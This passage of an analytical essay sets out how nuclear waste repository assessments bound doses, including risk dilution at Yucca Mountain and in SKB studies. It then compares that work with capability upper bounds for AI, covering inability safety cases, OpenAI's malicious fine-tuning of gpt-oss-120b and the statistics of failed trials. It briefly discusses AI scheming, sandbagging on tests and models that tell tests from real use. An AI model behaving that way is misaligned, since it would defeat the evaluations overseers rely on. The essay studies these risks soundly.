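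Wallace wrote for an organisation that campaigns against nuclear power, and a list of ways barriers could fail does not show that the dose would exceed a limit. But disposal organisations also have an interest in the result, and Wallace thinks that commercial pressure, unvalidated models and a shortage of independent scrutiny make biased interpretation likely. The dispute matters more where the copper is thinner. Wallace notes that Canada plans a copper layer of only 3 millimetres over steel, so an error of a few millimetres that Sweden's thicker copper could tolerate would be serious there.

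### Choosing a site with less to miss

Disposal organisations reply that choosing simple, stable sites reduces the scope for omissions. Nagra made this argument in its case for Opalinus Clay, where transport is mainly by diffusion and there are few other pathways. The reply is persuasive for thick clay, because a model of diffusion through an even layer has few parts and cores from boreholes can test several of them.

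But people have to judge a site's simplicity early, when they know least about it. Yucca Mountain also looked simple, with little rain and a deep water table, and Rechard maintains that on a large scale it remained so. The complications, including the fast paths, were in the details of the rock. Hydrologists still can't fully explain why the water table just north of the mountain drops by about 300 metres within 2 kilometres.

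Relying on a dry climate has also failed elsewhere in Nevada. In 2015, a closed landfill for low-level radioactive waste near Beatty exploded after several days of heavy rain. Decades earlier, workers had buried drums of sodium, a metal that reacts violently with water, believing the desert would keep them dry. Tyler explains that the drums corroded, and rain soaking through the cover reached the sodium.

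Building a repository can also complicate a simple site. At Yucca Mountain, the department decided to leave the tunnels open instead of filling them, which kept the packages cooler but meant that analysts had to model falling rock, packages knocking into one another and molten rock flowing down the tunnels. Clay avoids some of these problems, but a repository there still adds heat, cement and gas from corroding steel.

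### Checking the list

Analysts also guard against omissions by comparing their lists of features, events and processes with international ones, as Nagra did for Opalinus Clay. *FEP Management for Safety Assessment* (Gribi, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) describes two further checks. The team checked whether its calculations covered every item on its own list, and whether each computer program could represent the processes that mattered in the cases it was used for.

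The check on the programs addresses the kind of mistake made at Yucca Mountain. An analyst who had to show that a model could represent rapid flow in fractures would have noticed that a model of flow through pores could not. Comparing lists is less useful here, because fracture flow would have been on both lists.

A comparison also cannot reveal a process that no programme has thought of. Gribi and colleagues conceded that it gives only "broad assurance on completeness", because many important processes depend on the particular rock and design. They thought that more detailed assurance had to come from understanding the site, and that the method still required subjective judgement.

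Outsiders can also add to a list, though some of their suggestions turn out to be wrong. In the late 1980s, an Energy Department employee, Jerry Szymanski, proposed that earthquakes could force groundwater hundreds of metres upwards into the Yucca Mountain repository. A National Academy of Sciences panel found no evidence for this in 1992. Two years later, two scientists at Los Alamos suggested that buried waste might set off a nuclear explosion. The project developed a formal method for studying the possibility and concluded that a nuclear chain reaction was too improbable to include. Scientists could test both suggestions because they were specific, whereas the sceptics' general warning that something may be missing is hard to refute or act on because it contains no hypothesis to test.

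### Correcting mistakes before closure

Developers apply for permission in stages, so they can find errors while they can still change the design or take the waste out. Yucca Mountain partly supports this reply. Scientists found the higher flow and the possible fast paths, and engineers changed the packages, before anyone had buried waste there.

But they could not change the site. Congress had made Yucca Mountain the only candidate in 1987, when detailed study was just beginning. As a result, Tyler writes, the site had to meet the safety standard, and the project had no chance to change course when researchers found signs of fast-moving water. In 1999, the Department of Energy's *General Guidelines for the Recommendation of Sites for Nuclear Waste Repositories* proposed changing the rules for judging the site, and the department adopted new rules in 2001. Cochran says the new rules dropped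 the geological criteria that the mountain had trouble meeting. The department's defenders could point out that regulators were also moving from separate requirements for each barrier to a single limit on dose. Even so, a programme studying several sites could have responded to bad news about the rock by choosing another site.

Spending money on a site makes it harder to abandon. In 1982, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected underground study of a hard-rock site to cost less than 40 million dollars. According to Rechard, the project had spent about 11 billion (in 2010 dollars) by the licensing stage. Programmes can change course more easily if they study several sites cheaply before committing to one, as long as boreholes can reveal the important surprises without a tunnel.

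Staged decisions are most useful for errors that digging can reveal. Fast water left traces in the rock that scientists could collect within a few years. But if copper corrodes a little faster than SKB expects, or bentonite slowly changes over 50,000 years, the effect may be too small to detect before the tunnels close. Laboratory experiments can speed up some of these processes with heat or stronger chemicals, but scientists must then assume that the faster reaction is the same one that will occur in the repository.

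## Whether the cautious direction can be known in advance

Even when a model includes every process that matters, analysts can get a bound wrong by changing an input in the wrong direction. To overstate the dose deliberately, they have to know whether raising each input raises or lowers the dose. Sometimes they can prove this. In other cases the answer depends on which substance, period or person they consider, and allowing for more uncertainty can lower the calculated dose.

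### When the worst value is at one end

In the diffusion formula for clay, the share of a substance that gets through falls as the crossing time grows. A thinner layer, weaker sorption or faster diffusion shortens that time, so each lets more through whatever values the other inputs have. Analysts can therefore set all three to their worst values and be sure that no other combination gives a larger share. If they start from any other combination and change the inputs to their worst values one at a time, the share never falls.

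This works only if the direction stays the same whatever the other inputs are, which is more than analysts usually check. Vigfusson, Maudoux and colleagues (2007), in *European Pilot Study on The Regulatory Review of the Safety Case*, wrote for regulators in five countries. They define a conservative value as one that gives a high calculated impact with "all other parameters being unchanged". A test like that establishes the direction at one setting of the other inputs. (They also use Nagra's two labels the other way round, so that "pessimistic" is the stricter word.)

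The worst value can also lie in the middle of the range. Suppose buried waste can release at most 10 grams of some substance a year, and each cubic metre of water reaching it can dissolve 1 gram. The dissolved substance mixes with 1,000 cubic metres of clean groundwater a year, plus another 100 for every cubic metre that reaches the waste, because a wetter climate increases both flows.

| Water reaching the waste (m³ a year) | Substance released (g a year) | Clean water mixed in (m³ a year) | Concentration in a well (g per m³) |
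|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,100 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 10 | 11,000 | 0.0009 |

Hardly any waste dissolves when there is little water, and once the waste can release no more, extra water only dilutes what has dissolved. An analyst who tried only the driest and wettest cases would get the same low concentration from both and miss one more than five times higher in between.

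### Where the cautious direction reverses

Several of Nagra's reserve FEPs are processes that lock radioactive atoms into new minerals or hold them permanently on clay. Leaving these processes out raises the calculated dose as long as the atoms stay there. But if the groundwater chemistry later changed and dissolved the minerals, the accumulated atoms could leave much faster than they arrived. As a rough illustration, suppose technetium-99, which has a half-life of about 211,000 years, reaches such minerals at a constant rate for 100,000 years, and a chemical change then releases all of it within 1,000 years. Allowing for decay, the technetium would leave about 85 times faster than if the minerals had never held it.

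How much this matters depends on the site. Nagra expected the chemistry of the Opalinus Clay to stay effectively stable for several million years, with only a small fall in salinity, so leaving out the minerals was very probably cautious there. At Yucca Mountain it was an open question, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already raised about technetium.

The year in which canisters fail raises a similar difficulty. Assuming an early date is cautious for carbon-14, because about two thirds of it decays between the years 1,000 and 10,000. Radium-226 increases with time instead. Fresh fuel contains almost none, because factories separate it from the uranium, and it grows back slowly as uranium-234 decays to thorium-230 and then to radium. By a rough calculation, fuel that is 100,000 years old contains about seven times as much radium as fuel that is 10,000 years old.

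Assuming early failure does not mislead in a calculation that runs for a million years, because radium keeps forming in whatever fuel has not yet dissolved. It could mislead an analyst who stopped the calculation early, or who chose one early date for a borehole through a canister and looked only at radium. Radium matters, at least in Sweden. In an example calculation for the Swedish design, A. Hedin of SKB included 17 radioactive substances and found that iodine-129 and radium-226 alone gave almost the same result. Radium caused nearly all of the highest 1 percent of doses.

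Hedin's paper appears in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Management of Uncertainty in Safety Cases and the Role of Risk* (2004), the proceedings of a workshop in Stockholm. He also tested whether it matters if inputs vary together. He assumed that one in every thousand of the 4,500 canisters had a defect. In one version, each defective canister had its own rock conditions and its own kind of defect. In the other, all the defective canisters in a given run had the same properties. The average dose was the same, as he expected, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts vary together. The spread was also similar, which he had not assumed in advance.

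Assuming that all the inputs vary together is not always cautious. It usually makes the high doses higher and the low doses lower, so it is cautious if we judge a repository by its worst few percent of model runs, but it makes no difference if we judge it by the average. If one input raises the dose and another lowers it, the assumption can also exclude the worst combination, in which the first is high and the second is low.

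In the same volume, the consultants R. Wilmot and P. Robinson warn that ignoring a real link between inputs can also raise or lower the result, because the computer draws combinations that could not occur. Some analysts look for impossible combinations afterwards and delete them, but they tend to examine the runs with the highest doses most closely, so impossible runs with low doses stay in and pull the average down.

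### How admitting more uncertainty can lower the dose

Wilmot and Robinson mainly discussed an effect they call risk dilution, which reviewers had noticed more than 20 years earlier at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The developer had apparently lowered its estimate of the risk by admitting that it was less sure when certain events would happen. For a repository, this amounts to dose dilution, in which greater uncertainty about when or where a release happens lowers the average peak dose.

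Suppose a repository will give people a dose of 1 mSv a year for 1,000 years in every possible future, and only the start date is uncertain. If analysts think any start within a 100,000-year range is equally likely, the chance that people are receiving the dose in a particular year is about 1,000 in 100,000, or 1 percent, so the average dose in that year is about 0.01 mSv. Narrowing the range to 10,000 years would raise the average to 0.1 mSv, and narrowing it to 1,000 years would raise it to as much as 1 mSv. Under a limit of 0.1 mSv, the same repository would pass with the widest range and fail with the narrowest, even though the analysts using the narrowest range know more about when the dose will begin.

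Greater uncertainty about the size of the dose usually raises the calculated risk. If analysts think an input lies between 1 and 10, with each doubling equally likely, its average is 3.9. If they widen the range to between 0.1 and 100, the average rises to 14.5. For this reason Wilmot and Robinson expected badly chosen ranges to overstate the risk more often than they diluted it. They saw the treatment of random future events as the lasting problem.

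Two ways of summarising a probabilistic calculation reveal the effect:

- For the *peak of the average*, analysts average the doses from all the runs for each year, then take the highest of these yearly averages.
- For the *average of the peaks*, they take the highest dose in each run, whenever it occurs, then average those.

In the example with the 100,000-year range, the peak of the average is 0.01 mSv and the average of the peaks is 1 mSv. The peak of the average can never exceed the average of the peaks, because a run's dose in any year cannot exceed that run's peak.

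The size of the gap depends on how long each dose lasts compared with the uncertainty about its timing. Wilmot and Robinson contrast a new fault that opens a permanent path to the surface with an event whose effects soon end. Because the fault stays open, more runs include it over time and the average climbs towards the full dose. With a brief event, most runs in any given year have either not reached it or already passed it, so the average stays well below the full dose.

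They then tried this on a real model from an earlier SKB study, SR 97, in which a canister has a pinhole that suddenly becomes much larger. SKB had assumed the enlargement would happen at 20,000 years. Wilmot and Robinson let it happen at any time between 1,000 and 100,000 years, with early times more likely, and ran the model 100 times. Then they removed two processes that spread the release out, by letting substances pass quickly through the enlarged hole into the bentonite and by stopping them from diffusing out of the fractures into solid rock.

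| Model | Peak of the average (mSv a year) | Average of the peaks (mSv a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example, 100,000-year range | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| SR 97 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000019 | 1.55 |
| SR 97 with less spreading | 0.0000026 | 0.0000091 | 3.47 |

They concluded that serious dilution is unlikely in this type of repository, because the barriers that an event leaves intact spread the release over a long time. The evidence covers only one kind of event in one model, and they invented the range of times for the purpose. But in the table, removing the two processes raised the average of the peaks about 48-fold and the peak of the average only about 22-fold, so someone using the second figure to judge the effect of those processes would have underestimated it by about half.

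### Why simultaneous failure avoids the effect

Nagra's Reference Case has no dose dilution from canister failure, because every canister fails in the year 10,000 and there is no range of failure dates to average over.

Spreading the failures over time would lower the calculated dose, either because the canisters fail at different times or because nobody knows when they will all fail together. Suppose that all 2,795 canisters failing together would give 1 mSv a year for 1,000 years. If the canisters fail independently at times scattered over 100,000 years, about 28 are releasing at any moment, and people in every period receive roughly 0.01 mSv a year. If they all fail together at an unknown time, people living during one 1,000-year period receive 1 mSv a year and everyone else receives nothing. The average dose curve is at 0.01 mSv a year in both cases, but the average of the peak doses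 is slightly above 0.01 mSv a year in the first case and 1 mSv a year in the second.

Assuming a single failure date protects analysts from confusing these two situations, because the calculated dose is at least as high as in either one. They still have to choose the date, and should try several, as Nagra did. In thick clay, even a range of failure dates that reflected the real uncertainty would cause very little dilution, because the iodine release lasts so long.

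### Wells that come and go

Uncertainty about location can have the same effect. SKB also runs SFR, an underground repository near Forsmark for less hazardous waste. In a 2001 assessment, SKB considered people who might drill a well into contaminated groundwater. The contaminated area would cover about 0.2 square kilometres, and the region has about 0.5 wells per square kilometre, so the area would contain 0.1 wells on average. SKB therefore multiplied the dose from a well by 0.1.

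Wilmot and Robinson objected that wells don't last. An average of 0.1 means that over a long period there is a well in the contaminated water about a tenth of the time, and while it is there its users receive the whole dose. If a well lasts 50 years and the contamination lasts 2,000, around four wells should be drilled into it on average, and the chance of none is about 2 percent. Some people would then almost certainly receive close to the full dose. SKB's figure is a fair estimate of the risk to a person in a randomly chosen year, but it is about ten times too low for the people who use the well.

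They thought that analysts should assume a well in the worst place if wells are common, but that taking some credit for their rarity may be fair if wells are very rare. They called the correct approach "unclear" for the cases in between.

### Which average regulators use

*Risk Dilution in a HLW Repository Risk Assessment* (Bolado Lavin, 2006) describes the peak of the average as the most widely used measure of risk from repositories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose it for Yucca Mountain. Its supporters point out that the peaks in different runs may be tens of thousands of years apart, so the average of the peaks combines doses that could not all reach the same person.

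That is a good argument if the rule limits an individual's risk. In the simple example, someone born in the year 50,000 has only a 1 percent chance, as far as anyone can tell today, of living through the bad period. The argument is weaker if the rule requires the dose to stay below a limit at all times, as the Swiss rule does for expected events, because the dose in the example is practically certain to be ten times the Swiss limit for 1,000 years.

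The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2008) requires the yearly risk of harmful effects to stay below one in a million for a representative person in the most exposed group. Hedin converted this to an average dose of about 0.014 mSv a year. The simple example, which averages 0.01 mSv, would pass, although the people living through the release would receive about seventy times the permitted average. In Hedin's own calculation, releases from defective canisters could begin at any time between 300 and 200,000 years, and he plotted the distribution of peak doses beside the yearly averages.

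Wilmot and Robinson doubted that regulators could write one rule to prevent dilution, since it arises in so many ways. The only general requirement they proposed was that developers report the ratio between the two averages over several periods and explain any ratio above 10. Regulators could also ask for calculations with the event fixed at particular dates, and should be suspicious if most runs contain a high dose but the average stays low.

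Whether a ratio of 10 matters depends on how far the calculated dose is below the limit. A programme with a dose 2,000 times below the limit could ignore it, but if the dose were only three times below, even the ratio of 3.47 from the altered SR 97 model would matter. Wilmot and Robinson made the same point about results close to a target.

Other regulators have treated this as a matter of judgement. A report for SKI (2002), then Sweden's nuclear power inspectorate, lists risk dilution among the choices that could change a calculated result without changing how the repository performs. The UK's Environment Agency (2005) studied whether to judge a repository by its average risk or by the whole profile of doses and their probabilities. Vigfusson and colleagues thought that even specialists found risk dilution hard to understand, and recommended that developers present both probabilistic calculations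 and ones with fixed assumptions. An international review of the Yucca Mountain assessment found in 2002 that dilution was possible there, but neither the reviewers nor the Department of Energy calculated how large it was.

### Checking the direction

The simplest check is to change one input at a time and see which way the dose moves. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this with a model the Department of Energy had built to study the peak dose at Yucca Mountain. EPA's *Uncertainty and the “Sharpness” of the Performance Assessment Tool* (2008) describes twelve variations, including faster corrosion, drip shields that do nothing and no delay in the groundwater. The agency also tried both extremes for the amount of water seeping into the mountain. In the standard version, each run used low, medium or high infiltration, chosen at random, and the average dose peaked at 1.25 mSv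 a year. As expected, more water meant a higher dose, with a peak of 0.84 mSv when every run used low infiltration and 1.62 mSv when every run used high infiltration.

Random sampling can obscure such a result. The standard version gave 1.25 mSv with 1,000 runs but 1.60 mSv with 300, almost the same as the high-infiltration figure. An analyst who compared two sets of 300 runs could easily infer a direction that wasn't real, or miss a real one, unless both sets used the same random draws for the other inputs.

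Trying both extremes also fails when the worst value is in the middle, as in the well example at the start of this section, though testing a few intermediate values would catch that case. Changing inputs one at a time can't show when the cautious direction for one input depends on the value of another, and only one of EPA's twelve variations changed two inputs at once. Testing every combination of high and low values soon becomes impractical, because 20 inputs have more than a million combinations.

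Analysts can avoid much of this by bounding the whole system instead of each part. In the well example, the waste releases at most 10 grams a year, and at least 1,000 cubic metres of clean water dilute it, so the concentration cannot exceed 0.01 grams per cubic metre, however much water reaches the waste. This limit is twice the highest value in the table, but analysts can use it without knowing whether more flow raises or lowers the concentration.

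Hedin uses a similar argument for scenarios. SKB can't say how likely it is that the pattern of past ice ages will repeat or that greenhouse warming will disrupt it, but the two can't both happen. Whatever their probabilities, the probability-weighted dose in any year can't exceed the higher of the two scenarios' doses, so SKB can use the higher dose for each year without knowing the probabilities. Dilution could still occur within either scenario if its own calculation averaged over uncertain dates.

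A bound on the whole system needs only a few facts, but they must hold under every condition. For example, at least 1,000 cubic metres of clean water would have to flow even in the driest climate.

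## Upper bounds on what an AI model can do

Once developers publish an AI model's parameters, or weights, they can't recall the model, and anyone can modify it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

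Such a developer would like a bound similar to the one on the contaminated well, which held no matter how much water reached the waste. The nearest equivalent is a limit on what the model can do. An inability argument is the claim that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

The case for relying on this argument is strong. If a model can't give useful help with making a biological weapon, the developer doesn't need to forecast how many people will seek that help or how cleverly they will word their requests, which nobody can do. Clymer and colleagues set out the argument in detail in *Safety Cases* (2024) and meant it to hold even for a published model with every restriction removed. Their main alternatives rely on restrictions around a model or on its good behaviour, and someone who has the weights can remove both. Developers can also test the claim before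 release by attacking their own model as often as their resources allow, whereas nobody can observe a waste canister for 10,000 years.

Clymer and colleagues thought that an inability argument could show on its own that the risk of catastrophe was acceptably low. But they expected this kind of argument to fail for much more capable systems. A system that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Later in 2024, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues reported in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments.

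### From a harm to a test score

Clymer and colleagues' argument has five main steps:

- A team playing the attackers names the harm and works out how someone could cause it with an unrestricted model.
- The team designs safe substitutes, called proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the real attack.
- The testers try to make the model succeed, including by training it further. This effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation.
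- The developer argues that the model will stay incapable while people use it, and that real attackers are not much more inventive than the team.
- Since the team will have missed something, the developer also shows a margin of safety, for example by testing whether the model fails even at much easier versions of the task.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to cyberattacks. In one example, a technically minded non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI does not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. Evaluators would first measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the puzzles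 without the AI, so that they can translate the AI's score into a level of human skill.

They suggested concentrating on the easiest harmful scenarios, because a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones. That inference is reasonable for people, but a model can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at ones they find hard. Concentrating on the easiest scenarios may therefore miss the dangerous one, just as testing only the driest and wettest cases in a dose model may.

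The harm must also depend on the capability the testers measure. Google DeepMind made an explicit claim of this kind in a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers don't share. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

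In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers praised how explicit this argument was, but looked for cases where severe harm had needed no stealth. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is 1 billion dollars. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a saboteur could do the same on purpose. But they do weaken DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops nearly all employees from causing severe harm.

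They also noted that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or explained what evidence would invalidate the case. It was unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A dose limit specifies a quantity, a group of people and a period. Without a similarly specific limit for AI, an outsider can't check whether a capability bound is low enough.

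Goemans and colleagues acknowledged that attacks nobody has imagined leave another gap. They proposed watching for new attacks after release, revising the safety case and taking the model offline in an emergency. Nobody can take an open-weight model offline, so they thought its safety case might need more foresight.

### Why test scores are lower bounds

Nagra's analysts could choose inputs that pushed the calculated dose above the real one. AI testers can't do this with a score. Let *c* be the best score that the testers get from a model, and *C* the best that any attacker could get from it. The testers try only some of the possible methods, so apart from luck and faulty tests, *c* cannot be higher than *C*. If the model becomes dangerous at a score of *H*, it is safe only if

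*C* − *c* < *H* − *c*

The right-hand side is the margin, which the testers can estimate if they know *H*. The left-hand side is the capability they failed to bring out. OpenAI says in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that its cybersecurity results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability".

Refusals can hide a large part of what a model can do. On an OpenAI test of long questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts trained refusals in the same category as the claim that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it. Only the claim about modification can serve as a bound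 for an open-weight model.

Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get from its weights. Concordia AI works on AI safety, and Z.AI develops open-weight models in China. They say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that simulating an attacker's modifications gives "tighter upper bounds". But a simulation also tries only some of the possible methods, so its result is still a lower bound, though a higher one. The developer therefore still needs a margin, but it can be smaller.

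Goemans and colleagues advised testers to keep improving their prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. In 2024 they considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, very unlikely in the models of the time, and thought further training would usually expose it. By 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI were reporting that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a poor score weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

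### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the closest AI counterpart to a bounding calculation. (This is Eric Wallace of OpenAI, not the Wallace who wrote the Greenpeace review.) The paper criticizes earlier open releases for reporting how often the published model refused harmful requests, because attackers would use a modified version. The researchers instead used malicious fine-tuning, in which developers train their own model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it.

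The assumed attacker has technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of, for example, several million dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost 4.2 million dollars at an assumed 2 dollars an hour, an amount within that budget. The restriction therefore depends mostly on the attacker lacking expertise, data and money for failed attempts.

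The team first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on cybersecurity puzzles. They did not release either version.

Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could otherwise get, in creating known biological threats. The team's main comparison was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse.

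| Biology test | Human comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against people | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | about 20 percent (experts) | above | below |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (multiple choice) | 63 percent (a strong expert); 80 percent (the experts' most common answers) | above the first, no higher than the second | one point above |
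| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42 percent (median expert); 54 percent (stronger expert baseline) | below both | below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4 percent (a strong expert) | below | below |

The fine-tuned model was therefore better than specialists at some written questions about weapons, but worse at working out why an experiment had failed. Whether this makes it safe depends on how much a novice needs help with troubleshooting. OpenAI treated troubleshooting as important and kept the test of published procedures when an outside reviewer suggested dropping it. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

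The cybersecurity version never scored higher than o3. On professional-level puzzles it scored three percentage points lower than o3, and its small gain over the original model was within the margin of error. The team also tried training on successful solutions, and having the model propose several next steps and choose the best one. No method added more than four points.

The hardest tests were five "cyber ranges", emulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether hints helped. Wallace and colleagues, who tested a version from shortly before release, wrote that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints". According to the OpenAI model card, which covers the released version, no model solved any range even with hints. If hints did help, the zero scores understate how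 close the models were to succeeding.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

### What thirty failures prove

A score of zero gives a bound only when combined with the number of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

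(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*. Sixty attempts without a success give a bound of 5 percent, and 300 give 1 percent.

OpenAI ran 30 trials on each range, which gives an upper bound of about 9.5 percent on the success rate per attempt. An attacker can try more than once, and at that rate would succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 70 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that 12 attempts have less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding, testers would need about 700 failures in a row. Together, the five ranges give a tighter bound of about 2 percent on the average success rate, but a model could still be much better at one range than at the others.

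The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model keeps failing for the same reason, 30 failures may say little more than a handful. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this when they estimated how repeated attempts would help on the puzzles. They wrote the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *α* is 1 for independent attempts and smaller if they tend to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that *α* were 0.5. Thirty failures would then count as only about 5.5 independent ones, and the bound on a single attempt would rise from 9.5 to 42 percent.

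They fitted this formula to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published code for weaknesses offline, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Testing each step of a task separately can give a tighter upper bound than repeating the whole task. Balesni and colleagues suggested this for tasks on which every trial fails. Suppose an attack needs three steps and the model manages each in 10 percent of trials. If the steps are independent, it should complete the attack once in a thousand attempts. To show directly that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need about 3,000 straight failures. The estimate is too low if success at one step makes success at the next more likely, or if the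 model finds a route that skips a step.

The calculation covers only the elicitation the testers used, however they do it. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. If someone corrects these weaknesses, *p* changes, and the earlier failures no longer bound it. Thousands more trials with the same set-up would make the bound more precise but would not cover that possibility.

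### How conservative the study was

Some of the team's choices raised the estimate. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, which few attackers could match. Building their datasets also took more expertise than a novice would have, while the High level in biology concerns help to novices.

Using expert-built data is a less cautious assumption than it appears. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that a capable team can modify an open-weight model and republish it, so ordinary users don't need the team's skills. A test in which experts train the model and novices use it therefore realistically represents a leak or a deliberate release.

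Wallace and colleagues listed several ways in which they might have underestimated the model:

- Their training data was fairly small and uneven. For example, it had many cryptography puzzles but no real software flaws that were unknown to the maker.
- They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had gotten better results with systems that keep track of progress and pass subtasks to other agents.
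- They did not retrain it on the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.
- They used harmless substitutes for most dangerous tasks, and random variation made some scores uncertain by several points.

OpenAI's filtering had roughly halved the amount of certain biological material in gpt-oss-120b's original training data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model without the same reduction. The team suggested that attackers might therefore gain little by adding such material back. This evidence is indirect, since nobody trained gpt-oss-120b on the missing material.

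The result also applies only to the kind of attacker OpenAI assumed. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions did not cover this case, which could arise without the start-up intending any harm.

Even if the assumption about the attacker is correct, the margin is small. METR described o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, and noted that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. Finding that gpt-oss-120b is about as capable as o3, or slightly less, therefore shows only that it is just below the threshold. By contrast, the dose in Nagra's Reference Case was about 2,000 times below the Swiss limit. AI testers can't express their margin as a ratio, because nobody knows how many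 points on a biology test correspond to a doubling of the danger.

Outsiders also can't check how wide the margin is, because OpenAI has not published what a model must score to count as High. When METR asked for clear criteria and reasons for them, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. OpenAI set the limit, ran the tests and judged the result itself, whereas the 0.1 mSv limit for Nagra's study came from Swiss regulators, who had published it nine years earlier.

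METR's review improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones, including adding training data on faulty laboratory procedures and rechecking a test that had overstated scores. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days. OpenAI also did not ask METR whether it should publish the weights.

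Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that an attacker with strong methods and a few million dollars could not easily have made gpt-oss-120b much more capable than o3 in these two areas. Showing that no attacker could ever make the model dangerous would require a larger margin and a published threshold.

### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what attackers could already do. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from models and tools people can already get, rather than absolute risk, the whole risk a model poses. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, withholding a new one may do little to stop an attacker, and it would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

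OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The clearest exception was the test on unpublished laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss-120b beat the others even before malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not fine-tune the other models this way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This makes the comparison conservative, because it overstates how much gpt-oss-120b adds.

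A model's marginal risk also depends on when it is assessed. SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528, which it regarded as the best open-weight model available. But before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, two Chinese developers published Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI concluded that these had caught up. Their release reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b by raising the existing risk.

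Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or beyond without any single release being a clear jump. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 30 percent on a test, that 54 percent is the dangerous level, and that developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 points. If each release adds the full 3 points, the eighth reaches 54 percent, yet every developer can correctly say that its own model added little. Concordia AI and Z.AI make the same point and recommend that developers periodically review the combined effect of past releases.

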